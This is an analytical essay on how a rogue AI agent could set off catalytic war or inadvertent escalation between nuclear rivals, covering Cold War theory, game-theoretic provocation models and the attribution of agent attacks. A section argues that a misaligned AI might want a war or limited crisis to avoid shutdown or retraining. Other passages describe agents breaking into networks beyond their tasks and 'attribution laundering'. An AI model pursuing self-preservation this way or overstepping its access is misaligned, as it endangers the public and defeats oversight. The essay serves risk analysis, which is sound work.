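# Catalytic War and Inadvertent Escalation Triggered by a Rogue AI

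## What catalytic war, inadvertent escalation and rogue AI mean

A catalytic war is one that a third party sets off between two powers. Strategists took up the idea around 1960, when they feared that a small nuclear state might start a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. Artificial intelligence software that acts without any government's orders is a possible third party that they did not consider. Suppose that states A and B are rivals and both have nuclear weapons. A company in A builds an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps by operating other software. The agent gets into the control network of a power company in B and damages the grid. Engineers in B trace the commands to servers in A, and B's leaders must decide whether A's government ordered the attack.

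Alpert describes the same problem in general terms in *What if an AI system started a war that no one wanted?*, a commentary on Xi Jinping's 2026 state visit to Washington. Alpert writes that AI systems could cause hostile actions without any political decision to take them.

### Accidental, inadvertent, catalytic

An accidental war begins with a malfunction, a false warning or an unauthorised act. The grid case would lead to an accidental war if the agent broke in because of a flaw in its training, A's government knew nothing about it, and B mistook the blackout for the start of an attack and struck.

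Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately and the other sees the act as crossing a threshold that the first side did not mean to cross. Suppose B wants to punish A in a limited way without going to war, so it disables an air-defence network in A. A's commanders also use that network to watch for nuclear attack, and they interpret its loss as preparation for a first strike. B meant to disable the network but did not know how A would interpret this.

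Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation in nearly the same way. In accidental escalation, a state escalates unintentionally, through a technical fault, human error or incomplete control of its forces. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but unknowingly crosses an adversary's red line. They know of no accidental war in history, though they do find cases of unintended escalation. Both definitions assume that a state committed the act. In the grid case, A's government has done nothing and B only believes that it has, so neither definition fits unless it is extended to include B's mistake about who acted.

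Older texts use these terms more loosely. Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, included unauthorised behaviour and misunderstood orders under "inadvertent war", but both count as accidents in the later usage.

A war is "catalytic" if a third party set it off. In the strict sense, the third party does so deliberately, for its own reasons. The broader sense also includes wars that a third party sets off unintentionally, so a war can be both accidental and catalytic. Whether the grid case counts as catalytic depends on whether the agent is regarded as a party in its own right or as a piece of A's equipment that went wrong. A's government would probably call it an accident, but B's might see no difference between A's companies and A.

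### Kahn's list

This classification goes back to Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* sold 30,000 copies and brought the specialists' topics to the general public (Wohlstetter, 2010). In an essay that year for the journal *Daedalus*, Kahn (1960) listed five ways a war could start. The right-hand column applies each one to the grid case.

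| Kahn's category | What he put under it | The grid case in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental war | False alarms, self-fulfilling prophecy, unauthorised behaviour, mechanical or human error | The agent acts on nobody's orders and B mistakes the blackout for an attack |
| Rationality of irrationality | The game of chicken, in which each side commits itself irrevocably so that the other must yield | B sets a deadline for A to hand over the culprits, A has publicly refused, and neither can retreat |
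| Calculation | Preventive war, pre-emptive war, war for world domination | B concludes that war with A is coming anyway and prefers to strike first |
| Escalation | A crisis that grows in violence or scope until it triggers one of the other reactions | B damages A's grid in return, and A answers against B's military networks |
| Catalytic war | An ambitious or a desperate third nation | Somebody sent the agent against B so that A and B would fight |

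Kahn ordered the list by his own rough estimate of probability, from most to least likely. He put accidental war first because he thought the other four were even less likely, not because he thought it was likely. He wrote that it would be hard to convince him that the chance of accidental war exceeded one in ten a year, that even one in a hundred would be unsatisfactory, and that nobody could estimate the figure realistically. He put catalytic war last, for reasons best discussed with the Cold War debate and the formal theory that Donald Kobe built on the idea. Kahn also warned that the categories overlap and that a war might start in a way nobody had thought of.

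The self-fulfilling prophecy, a form of accidental war, matters a good deal for the grid case. One side receives an ambiguous warning and takes a precaution, such as raising the alert level of its bombers. The other side interprets this as aggressive and takes a precaution of its own, which seems to the first side to confirm the original warning. The exchange can continue until neither side feels able to stop, even though every step was defensive.

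Kahn's essay also includes a thought experiment similar to the rogue-AI problem. An American submarine accidentally launches missiles at the United States, and the captain tells Washington before they land. Moscow sees the explosions but may not know where the missiles came from. Even if it knows that they were not Soviet, it may strike first because it doubts that Washington will wait to find out. Washington cannot be sure what Moscow has seen, and may think it safer to strike than to spend the remaining minutes explaining that it knows the Soviets are innocent.

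The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point the same year in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960): "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident can trigger a decision, so he thought governments should constrain the decisions that follow accidents as well as prevent the accidents themselves. On this view, B's leaders or A's would start any war in the grid case, not the agent, however much damage it did. The useful questions are what those leaders know, how long they have to decide and what they expect to happen if they wait.

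The word "catalytic" has a second meaning in nuclear strategy that is easy to confuse with Kahn's. The political scientist Vipin Narang, in his work on how newer nuclear states choose a strategy, describes a "catalytic posture", in which a state uses its nuclear arsenal to draw a powerful patron into a crisis on its side. According to a review of his book for the Arms Control Association, he expects a state to choose this posture when it sees a reliable third-party patron at hand. Michael Krepon, on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2015), listed South Africa, Israel and Pakistan as states that began with such a posture. A state with a catalytic posture wants protection, whereas the third party in a catalytic war gets two other powers to fight each other. The two meanings are closest in the case of Kahn's "desperate" nation, which is losing a war and wants a larger power to attack its enemy.

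### What makes an AI system rogue

A rogue AI is an AI system that takes consequential actions without authorisation from its developer, its operator or any government. It need not be malicious, and the definition applies whether or not it has experiences of any kind. For example, an agent told to finish a security exercise as fast as it can would be acting as a rogue AI if, without permission, it broke into a real company's network to get a file that would help with the exercise.

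Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that AI tools can, under certain conditions, learn in unexpected ways that depart from what their users or designers intended. They placed this among the safety problems that researchers call "the control problem". Words like "aim" and "means to", when used of such a system, describe a pattern of behavior in which it picks steps that bring an outcome closer and switches to others when those fail.

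Some dangerous systems fall outside the definition. A weapon that fires under the rules its commanders gave it is not rogue, however bad the rules. Nor is a model that a hacker uses as a tool, since the hacker is then its operator and authorised what it did. Cases are harder to classify when an operator gave a vague instruction and the agent worked out the details itself. A court might take years to decide whether the company had in effect consented to what the agent did. B's leaders would care less about the company's negligence than about attribution, meaning whether A's government was behind the agent's actions.

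### Attribution, command and control, and warning

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack and on whose orders. B's engineers may establish beyond doubt that the commands came from the company's servers and still not know who, if anyone, ordered the attack. The company might work for A's intelligence service, a third state might have stolen the agent, or the agent might have acted alone.

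Misattribution means blaming an actor that did not order the attack. It can be an honest mistake, or the attacker can intend it, as in a false flag operation, which is designed to look like someone else's work. An article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which an attacker strikes two rivals at once and leads each to blame the other. It also argues that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about a rival, which makes them less likely to do the patient work needed to attribute an attack confidently.

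The problem predates computer networks. In 1962 Kahn asked how a nation should react if submarine-launched missiles destroyed two of its cities and several states owned submarines of that type. He added that an obvious suspect could make things worse, because a third power could then attack at less risk to itself. If an AI agent from a company in A carried out an attack, A would be the obvious suspect.

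The harm a wrong attribution can do depends on what B's armed forces are set up to do next. Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. It has to meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must always be ready when a legitimate authority gives the order, and nobody must ever use them by accident or without authority. An American procedure of the 1950s addressed the second demand by letting bombers leave their holding point for their targets only on "additional, unequivocal orders", which, Wohlstetter records, only the President could give.

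Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles on evidence of an incoming attack, before it lands, so that the attack cannot destroy them on the ground. Schelling pointed out that a leader whose forces can react within fifteen minutes must choose between acting on the warning, which risks starting a war over a false alarm, and waiting, which risks losing the force if the alarm is real. (The best-known false alarm is the Soviet satellite warning of 1983.) His answer was to build forces that can survive a first strike without needing warning, such as missiles in submarines. A state with such forces can wait, and its rival, knowing this, has less reason to hurry. Schelling said he could hardly imagine a full-scale war starting by accident or mischief unless both sides saw a great advantage in striking first.

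A blackout is much less likely than a missile warning to lead to nuclear escalation. The difference is smaller where nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks or bases, because harm to one then harms the other. Strategists call this condition entanglement.

### Four routes from an AI system to a war

An AI system could bring A and B to war, without either having planned it, by four routes:

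1. The AI means to provoke a war.
2. The AI pursues some other aim and trespasses on a sensitive system.
3. A state or group steers the AI and hides behind it.
4. The AI feeds a government false information that officials act on.

Route 1 is Kahn's catalytic war with an AI system in place of the ambitious nation. The agent damages B's grid, and its plan depends on B blaming A. This route demands a lot of the system, which needs an aim that a war would serve, a reasonably accurate forecast of how officials in B will react, and a way to hide its role until they have reacted. The chemical metaphor fits poorly because a catalyst comes out of the reaction unchanged, while an AI system that runs in data centres on grid power might not survive a nuclear war between the states that house them.

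On route 2, the agent needs no concept of war. It may be seeking computing capacity, passwords or the answers to a test, and the blackout is a side effect. The most important factor is which system it happens to break into. Breaking into a hospital's billing server is a crime that B's police will handle, but if the same agent breaks into the maintenance network of an early-warning radar for the same purpose, B could see it as preparation for an attack.

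The AI on route 3 looks rogue from outside but is following someone's instructions. The article for the Modern War Institute describes a case in which a state hires hackers to plant a fabricated video in a second state's intelligence systems. The video shows a third state's commanders plotting a first strike, and the second state attacks them. In 1962, Kahn worried about "arranged accidents", in which a large power could stage or counterfeit a missile launch by a small one to justify reprisals. The equivalent with AI would be a staged loss of control. If A's own government instructed the AI, there is no third party, B was right to suspect A, and "our AI did it" was a cover story.

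Route 4 does not need a rogue AI. An image classifier, a translation program or a chatbot can mislead officials while working as its owners set it up, and so can a person with a forged photograph. In another of the article's scenarios, false satellite images of one state's mobile missile launchers spread online during a tense period. The rival government cannot verify the images and, under pressure from its military to respond, strikes first. This scenario is fictional, and the article says it could end better if someone exposed the forgery or the accused state gave convincing reassurance through a back channel. The article also describes a real episode from 2016 with no known AI involvement. A website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons over Syria, and Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had them too. Israel's defence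 ministry then said the report was fictitious.

Route 4 belongs with the other three because everything after the first step is the same. Officials believe an attack has happened or is about to, they have little time to check, and the rival has to interpret whatever they do next. Horowitz and colleagues suggest automation bias as one reason officials might miss the error. People under pressure may defer to the system in front of them instead of using their own judgement.

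## The Cold War theory of catalytic war and the case against it

By the end of 1960 four states had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Strategists called the question of what would happen as more states did so the "Nth country problem". Each new arsenal added weapons that someone could steal, mishandle or fire by mistake. Catalytic war was a more specific fear. To start one, a new nuclear power would need to hit one superpower with a single weapon, lead it to blame the other, and then stay out of the exchange that followed.

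In their 1962 essay *Accidental War*, Goldstein and Miller cited a prediction by the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow that twelve countries would be able to make fissionable material by 1965. The Prussian theorist Clausewitz had assumed that weeks of diplomacy would precede a war, giving a government time to withdraw a threat that was going badly, and that no aggressor could win in its opening moves. Goldstein and Miller argued with concern that missiles had made both assumptions obsolete by cutting the time for manoeuvre to less than fifteen minutes. Both trends would help a catalytic attacker, because more countries could make the attempt and the victim would have less time to work out who had done it.

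Nevil Shute had already used the idea in a best-selling novel, *On the Beach* (1957). In the novel, Egypt bombs Washington with Russian-built aircraft, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. One character says that somebody had to decide within minutes, and that officials in Canberra now think he decided wrongly. A reviewer for Air & Space Forces Magazine suspected that the plot was "too easy", since it combined false alarms, misunderstandings, an Nth country and two large powers that were planning a war anyway.

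Kobe (1962) published *A theory of catalytic war* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Any theory of catalytic war has to account for the decisions of three governments, and the third party's plan depends on all of them. The third party must deliver its weapon without revealing where it came from, the victim must blame the rival superpower, the victim must strike before it learns the truth, the rival must retaliate in full, and neither superpower may turn on the third party. If these five steps were independent and each had an even chance, the plan would work about once in thirty-two attempts, and a failure could leave a small state facing a superpower it had just bombed. In practice the steps are not independent. During a crisis, a government ready to blame its rival is also readier to strike early, so the third party's odds are better when the two powers are already close to war.

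### Why strategists thought it unworkable

*'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) acknowledges that many people came to consider the idea unworkable, then tries to revive it. Four features of the Cold War counted against it: few actors could have triggered such a war, governments could trace a launch, leaders with survivable forces could wait before responding, and after 1963 the superpowers could talk to each other directly. An AI agent that attacks a power grid changes some of these conditions much more than others.

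Very few governments could have started a catalytic war, because it took a nuclear weapon, a way to deliver it and a reason to run the risk. Britain and France had weapons, but they were allies of the United States and a superpower war would probably have destroyed them too. Snow's twelve countries did not become nuclear powers on his schedule, and only China had joined the first four by the end of 1965. AI agents almost remove this obstacle. Any company, agency or criminal group that runs a capable agent could be the source of an attack on a grid, and if the agent is rogue, nobody has to want the attack. However, such an attack is far weaker than a nuclear one. A nuclear explosion in Washington would have put enormous pressure on a president to respond at once, whereas governments have many ways to respond to a blackout.

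Tracing a launch was also easier than tracing an intrusion. Radar operators can project a ballistic missile's path backwards, and an aircraft needs a base. The American strategist Bernard Brodie thought accidental war less likely than some people supposed. In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, he called it "an entirely reasonable assumption" that governments could usually tell an accidental outbreak from a deliberate attack. He was writing about accidents, but similar reasoning would make it harder for a third party to provoke a war by faking an attack. Moscow would have little reason to open a war with a single bomb, because that would leave nearly all of America's forces intact and alert. Kahn had raised a harder case, in which the missiles came from a submarine that could belong to any of several navies.

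In the grid case, the attack can be traced only as far as a server in A, but B's analysts can still ask, as Brodie's readers would have, why A would black out a city and leave its armed forces in barracks. That is a good reason to doubt that A was responsible, but it is weaker than in the nuclear case because a state might well damage a grid as a warning, or to test its access, without planning to go further.

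The objection that survives best is that a leader whose forces can ride out a first strike, as Schelling proposed, need not answer one explosion immediately. Commanders sometimes hesitated even without that assurance. Goldstein and Miller opened their essay with a press report about 24 November 1961, when a key electronic system failed at the North American air-defence command and for four minutes it seemed that the United States might be under nuclear attack. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, sent a global alert and rushed aircraft loaded with hydrogen bombs to the runways. Its commander did not alert the President because he suspected a fault in the warning system.

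A blackout destroys no missiles, so B loses little militarily by spending a week on the forensic work. In this respect, a cyberattack restores some of the delay that Clausewitz took for granted. This advantage depends on B trusting its own forces. Johnson writes in his Modern War Institute article that ballistic-missile submarines, once thought unhackable, are vulnerable to malware during construction and when they dock for maintenance or software updates. If B's leaders believed that the agent had reached such systems, they would no longer be sure they could retaliate later and would have less reason to wait.

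Washington and Moscow set up their hotline, a direct teletype link, in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. From then on, a third party's plan to set the two governments against each other had to work even if they talked first. The same link would help less with a rogue AI, even if each side were willing to believe the other. A government knows, or can quickly find out, whether it has launched a missile. But if a company's agent has attacked a foreign grid, the president of the company's home country has to ask the company, whose staff have to check their logs before they can answer. The two leaders could be talking within minutes without either of them knowing what had happened.

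### Johnson's revival of the idea

Johnson argues that a third party can now set off a nuclear war by interfering with the information on which nuclear states base their decisions, without a nuclear weapon or even a "dirty bomb" that spreads radioactive material. He concedes that less sophisticated groups probably couldn't attack early-warning satellites and radars, but expects AI and autonomy to enable more of them to do so.

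He gives three reasons why crises have become harder to manage. Officials receive more data than they can check, often from sources they cannot verify. Armed forces are automating more of the systems that support nuclear command, and operators may trust those systems too much. Forged audio, video and images are becoming cheaper and more convincing. These problems make each other worse. An officer with too many reports to read has more reason to rely on software that sorts them, and the software's inputs may include a forgery.

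Johnson bases much of this argument on psychological research into fast, intuitive judgement, which people fall back on when they have too much information or face unfamiliar technology. He uses it to answer the objection that leaders can wait, arguing that they may not use the time they have because they see what they expect to see. He also thinks leaders who feel overwhelmed may take bigger risks and prefer pre-emption to caution.

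His false-flag scenario is a double-sided catalytic attack and goes as follows:

1. A nonstate group carries out a deceptive cyber operation against two nuclear-armed rivals. It might manipulate data, send false signals or flood social media.
2. Neither state traces the operation to the group. Each believes that the other is responsible.
3. One of the two concludes that its rival is about to attack and strikes first.
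4. The other regards the strike as unprovoked aggression, and the war begins.

Attacking both sides makes direct communication less useful. If the group had attacked only one state, the accused government would know it was innocent and could concentrate on proving it. After a double-sided attack, each government believes it is the victim. When one calls to deny responsibility, the other has evidence against it and can dismiss its complaint about being attacked as a cover story. A rogue AI could produce this pattern without any plan to deceive. An agent that spread through networks in both A and B in search of computing capacity would leave each government with an intrusion to explain and the other state as the obvious suspect.

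The third step in Johnson's argument, from falsified data and social media posts to a pre-emptive attack on a nuclear power, is the least secure. The cases he cites fall well short of such an attack. In 2014 residents of a Louisiana parish received a fake text message about toxic fumes from an explosion at a chemical factory. In 2017 a fabricated video on Russian social media claimed that an American bomber had accidentally dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. People circulated both stories, but no government went to war over them. His stronger example is the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019, which involved a terrorist attack, disputed territory, two growing arsenals and implicit nuclear threats on social media, but that crisis was dangerous before anyone forged anything.

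Johnson himself limits the claim, expecting the worst results in a crisis when someone has compromised communications, nuclear forces are on high alert, leaders have little time, or a commander already has authority to launch. He adds that the risk is greatest when leaders are not acting rationally. With these conditions, his argument is that digital deception could turn an already dangerous crisis into war, though he does not estimate how often it would.

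Johnson took the idea further in his book *AI and the Bomb* (2023), which also covers inadvertent escalation. According to Arms Control Today's review, *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), he worries that nonstate actors and states without nuclear weapons could use AI to exploit the arsenals of states that have them. This is a new form of the Nth country problem, because governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons, which kept most nuclear rivalries between two states, but have no comparable limit on offensive AI. The reviewer also highlights Johnson's point that governments increasingly have to fear the actions of private firms as well as those of other states. B is in this position when an agent from a company in A breaks into its grid.

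In Johnson's scenarios, the third party is always a human group or government that wants a war, or at least a crisis, chooses the targets, and uses AI as a tool. Most of his reasoning also applies to a rogue AI, because the two states react to the evidence they have rather than to the attack's true origin. His account of how the attack starts does not apply, because it depends on a human planner. Without one, the AI must either reach the right systems by accident or have its own reason to start a war.

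In 2019, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green raised the related danger that third parties might hijack autonomous weapons. If someone took over one of A's armed drones and flew it into one of B's ships, B would recover wreckage from a weapon that really did belong to A's navy, which is more persuasive evidence against A than a server address. The drone would have no crew to refuse the order or radio home that something was wrong. The third party in this scenario is also human, but an AI agent with access to the drone's control network could do the same thing.

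### When a provocation works

These scenarios take for granted that a provoked state will respond aggressively. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, an article of 2012 in the *American Economic Review*, worked out when that is a sensible thing to expect. They analysed a game between the leaders of two countries, A and B. Each leader chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a hawkish action such as mobilising troops and a dovish action such as holding back. One leader's payoffs are:

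| | Rival is hawkish | Rival is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is hawkish** | −c | μ − c |
| **Leader is dovish** | −d | 0 |

Here c is the leader's cost of acting hawkishly, which the rival does not know. The benefit of being aggressive towards a peaceful rival is μ, and the damage from being peaceful when the rival is aggressive is d. If a leader thinks that the rival will be hawkish with probability p, the hawkish action is better than the dovish one by

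μ − c + (d − μ)p.

If d is larger than μ, this expression rises with p, so each leader has more reason to be aggressive when he expects aggression from the other. Economists call such actions strategic complements, and an arms race driven by fear is an example. If μ is larger, the expression falls as p rises, so a leader who expects aggression has more reason to back down. Economists call these actions strategic substitutes, and the game of chicken is a familiar example.

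Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist with influence in A, who knows how A's leader feels about conflict. A hawkish extremist, or provocateur, wants A to be aggressive and B to stay peaceful. He can only send a public message, and both leaders know what he wants, so it is surprising that he has any effect.

Made-up figures help show why he does. Let μ be 2 and d be 6, so that the actions are complements, and let each leader's cost be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Without the provocateur, each leader is hawkish if his cost is below about 3.3, which happens a third of the time, and both stay peaceful 44 per cent of the time.

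When the provocateur is added, the model has an equilibrium in which he acts only when A's leader has a cost between about 3.4 and 4.4. A leader in this range is a hesitant moderate, who stays peaceful if left alone but turns hawkish if he fears B enough. If his cost were lower, he would be hawkish anyway, and if it were higher, he would stay peaceful even when provoked, so in either case a provocation would only make B more dangerous. B's leader knows this, so when he sees a provocation, he infers that A is about to turn hawkish and does the same unless his own cost is above 6. A's leader foresees this reaction and turns hawkish out of fear, as B's leader expected.

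Without the provocateur, a moderate of this kind and his rival keep the peace two times in three and are never both hawkish. After a provocation they never keep the peace, and they are both hawkish 60 per cent of the time. The provocateur does some harm even when he stays silent, because B infers from his silence that A's leader is not one of the hesitant moderates, who would have kept the peace, and becomes slightly more suspicious. Across all cases, the chance of peace falls from 44 to 36 per cent.

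In this game, a provocation can start a conflict even though both governments know that a third party sent the message. So in the grid case, it might not be enough for B to establish that A's government gave no order. B would also have to believe that the incident was not about to make A more aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström add that provocateurs gain more power when the other side cannot distinguish their actions from those of the country's leaders.

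The mechanism needs a provocateur who knows what A's leader is like, however, because his message works by revealing this. An agent that broke into B's grid while looking for passwords reveals nothing about A's leader, and in the basic model both leaders would carry on as before. Domestic politics can still make both leaders more aggressive after such an accident. Baliga and Sjöström consider a leader who gains popularity by responding aggressively, and they cite Jimmy Carter's defeat in 1980 after the Iranian hostage crisis as an example of what happens to leaders who look weak. Suppose, with the same figures as before, that B's leader gains 1 unit from looking tough after the blackout. The chance that he acts hawkishly rises from 33 to 45 per cent. A's leader can see the pressure on B's leader, and his own chance of acting hawkishly rises from 33 to 38 per cent.

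A rogue AI that wanted A and B to fight would also differ from Baliga and Sjöström's provocateur, who provokes selectively because he would rather B stayed peaceful. The AI would send the provocation whatever A's leader was like. If both governments knew this, they would learn nothing from the provocation and could ignore it. The AI would therefore have to conceal its part in the attack, or do enough damage to change what the leaders stood to gain or lose.

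When actions are strategic substitutes, the provocateur fails because anything that makes B more hawkish makes A back down, and he wants A to do the opposite. The result for strategic complements still holds when there is a little doubt about how B will react. A small chance that B will back down when A turns aggressive gives the provocateur even more reason to try, but if that chance is large, the two sides' fears no longer reinforce each other and the provocation doesn't work.

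A provocateur's chances therefore depend on which of the two games nuclear powers are playing. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that actions are complements when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. Nuclear war between two states with survivable forces would be ruinous for both, and striking first would gain little. Their actions should therefore be substitutes, and a provocateur should not be able to get them to launch, which agrees with Schelling's view of accident and mischief.

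The smaller steps earlier in a crisis are different, because disabling some of a rival's servers takes little effort and may work only for the side that does it first. A provocation could therefore draw A and B into several rounds of retaliation at this level, even if neither would choose a nuclear exchange. One of these steps might then damage a system that the other side needs for its nuclear forces, making it seem dangerous to wait. Technology could make waiting seem dangerous more directly. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers a period in which AI automates scientific research and weapons change quickly, and it includes the possibility that a first strike could eliminate a rival's ability to retaliate. The prospect alone might give a state a reason to attack before the technology was ready, and rivals in that position would be much easier to provoke.

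### Would a rogue AI want a war?

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* mentions only in a footnote that misaligned AI agents (those whose goals conflict with their builders' goals) might deliberately start a nuclear war. It leaves the subject aside because the mechanisms are quite different from those that lead states to fight.

Such an agent would want a war, the argument goes, because people can switch it off, retrain it or take away its computers. If it is pursuing a goal that its developers would not accept, those people are its opponents. A war between A and B would keep both governments busy and end any cooperation between them on controlling AI. It might also persuade them to hand more military and industrial work to AI systems and to check those systems less. A long and frightening crisis would bring most of these advantages even without a nuclear explosion.

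However, the AI needs much of what a war would destroy. It needs power for its data centres and people to repair its machines and make new ones. Only a few factories make advanced chips, and they depend on suppliers in many countries. A nuclear exchange between A and B would probably destroy much of this, and even a conventional war could disrupt it for years. The plan is also risky before the war starts, because if investigators discovered it, A and B would have a common enemy and a strong reason to shut the AI down.

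A second footnote in the essay, about whether a nuclear war might be good for humanity by halting dangerous technology, bears on both arguments. The author thinks this unlikely because many people and most technological knowledge would survive. If so, an AI could not count on a war to get rid of its human opponents. The author also expects the surviving powers to be more fearful and hostile, with more incentive to rush towards powerful AI, and to take less care over it. That would suit some AI system, but possibly a later one rather than the one that started the war.

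The main dispute is over how much the AI depends on people. The objection is very strong for a system that relies on human technicians and a working grid, because starting a nuclear war would come close to destroying the system itself. It would be weaker for a system that controlled robots able to run power stations and build chips, if enough of the robots were out of range. The system's goal matters too. An agent that only aims to finish a task in the next hour has no reason to preserve its data centre for next year, though it is also hard to see why a war would help it finish.

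An AI would therefore more plausibly want a limited crisis, which offers most of the benefits and leaves the data centres standing. Such a crisis would be hard to arrange. Baliga and Sjöström found that a provocateur who does not know how A's leader will react may get the reverse of what he wants, with A staying peaceful while B turns aggressive. They also found that he is more likely to gain when tensions are already high. A crisis is also hardest to contain under those conditions. An AI that wanted to frighten A and B without destroying them would rely on their leaders to stop in time, and it would have no more control over that than the ambitious third nation on Kahn's list.

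## How a state comes to blame the wrong party

B's leaders can wrongly blame A's government for the blackout without making a technical mistake. To establish who attacked them, they must determine which machines carried out the attack, who was operating them, and on whose orders. If the agent acted alone, B can identify the machines correctly and still wrongly conclude that A's government ordered the attack.

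### Machines, actors and orders

Lin separates these questions with an invented example in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution. Someone takes over a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from the home computer of Karen, an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas, but George has broken into her computer and is typing the commands from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. Two weeks earlier, the group's leader had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service. The friend complained about activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco, but they did not discuss hacking.

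Investigators who traced the attack to Greece would have found the right machine and perhaps the right man, but they would still have to decide whether the attack was George's own idea, the group's or Russia's. His passport might also lead them to suspect China. Server logs cannot settle the question because they would not record a remark made over dinner. Lin writes that attribution also draws on informants, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics, and that deciding who is ultimately responsible is partly a legal and political judgement.

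Here is the grid case with the same questions:

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | If A's government ordered the attack | If the agent acted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machines? | Network logs, malware, internet addresses | The company's servers in A | The company's servers in A |
| Which actor? | Account records, the agent's own logs | The company's agent, told to attack | The company's agent, told to do something else |
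| On whose orders? | Intercepts, informants, documents, political context | A's government's | Nobody's |

B's engineers work mostly on the top row, where the two cases look identical.

Investigators are also not used to concluding that an attack was nobody's. Lin's essay *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes the perpetrator as a human being at a keyboard, though the abstract of a journal version says "often a human being", which allows for software. Lin adds that some behaviour is so unlikely to be accidental that investigators presume malice. An agent that steals passwords and moves from one machine to the next would fit that description. B's investigators would rule out an accident and look for someone with a motive, such as A's government.

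It is hard to prove that A's government gave no order. B's spies might find an order if there was one, but if they find nothing, B cannot tell from that alone whether no order was given or the spies missed it.

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) point out in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* that even an attack from a military base may lack official approval. They also recall the flood of traffic that overwhelmed Estonia's internet in 2007. Accusers first blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, but the person eventually fined was an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity.

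Lawyers have begun to separate the questions for AI systems too. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and holds that a finding on one does not entail a finding on another. Under its test for command responsibility, however, a commander who authorised the system can be responsible without ordering an attack, if they should have known what kind of acts it would carry out and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful ones. If A's intelligence service had released an agent to spy on B and the agent had then damaged the grid, A might be legally responsible for an attack it never wanted. A leader in B who heard only that A was "responsible" could easily take this to mean that A had attacked.

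### What an AI agent leaves behind

An agent can leave a fuller record of its work than a human hacker does. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined the traces left by an agent program called OpenClaw, including session transcripts, notes in its memory, timers that start tasks on a schedule and records of the tools it used. An investigator works backwards from a harmful action to find what prompted it, which could be a user's message, a stored note, a timer or the agent's own earlier reasoning. A transcript in which an official asked for the blackout would prove that it was ordered. If the transcript instead showed that the agent began with a harmless task and worked out the break-in for itself, that would be good evidence that nobody had asked for it. Neither transcript would be a complete account, since the written reasoning shows only part of how the model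 arrived at an action.

B does not have these transcripts. It has the traffic that reached its own network, while the company in A has the records of what the agent was doing and why. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) argues that agents are hard to attribute because of this split, not because they are especially anonymous. Its example is from 2026, when agents that the AI developer OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its test. Neither company could explain the whole event until they connected their investigations, and Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic and ask it to intervene. The paper proposes a protocol for victims to send details of an interaction to the responsible developer, who would then find the run that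 produced it.

That would help two companies that both want the answer. But in the grid case, B would be asking a company in A, a rival state, for evidence about whether A had attacked B, and A's government might want a say in what the company hands over.

B would also have reason to distrust any records it received. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposal for recording what agents do, says the central weakness of investigations after the fact is that the record "is produced by the suspects". When agents from several organisations work together, no party holds the whole record. The paper also describes "attribution laundering", in which a harmful act is spread over so many interchangeable agents that removing any one of them would have changed nothing. If a hundred agents each tried a few passwords on B's grid and pooled the results, any one agent's log might look almost innocent.

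It is therefore easier to implicate A from the records than to clear it. An order in the transcript would be strong evidence against A, but the absence of one would clear A only if B trusted that nobody had deleted it. Signs of automation, such as thousands of login attempts a minute, are easy to misread as evidence that A was not responsible. They suggest that software did the work, but A's intelligence service could use the same software.

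The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), which reports on a July 2025 meeting of fifty experts, warned that even short-lived autonomy might create new problems of attribution and escalation. It suggested adding agent-driven, harder-to-attribute attacks to crisis exercises. At the time of the meeting, participants knew of agents getting round safeguards only in controlled experiments. The break-in at Hugging Face has since made that part of the report out of date.

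### The same evidence in a crisis and in calm

When the evidence is incomplete, B's conclusion depends heavily on what its leaders already believed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much. The figures below are made up for illustration.

Suppose the evidence points to a company in A and its servers. B's analysts think the probability of finding such evidence would be only 0.6 if A's government had ordered the attack, since a government would often route an attack through somewhere else. They think it would be 0.1 if criminals were responsible, and 0.9 if an AI had acted alone, since the AI might have no reason to hide where it runs.

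| Explanation | Chance of this evidence | Belief before, in a crisis | Belief after | Belief before, in calm | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's government ordered it | 0.6 | 80% | 89% | 30% | 44% |
| Criminals did it | 0.1 | 15% | 3% | 50% | 12% |
| An AI acted alone | 0.9 | 5% | 8% | 20% | 44% |

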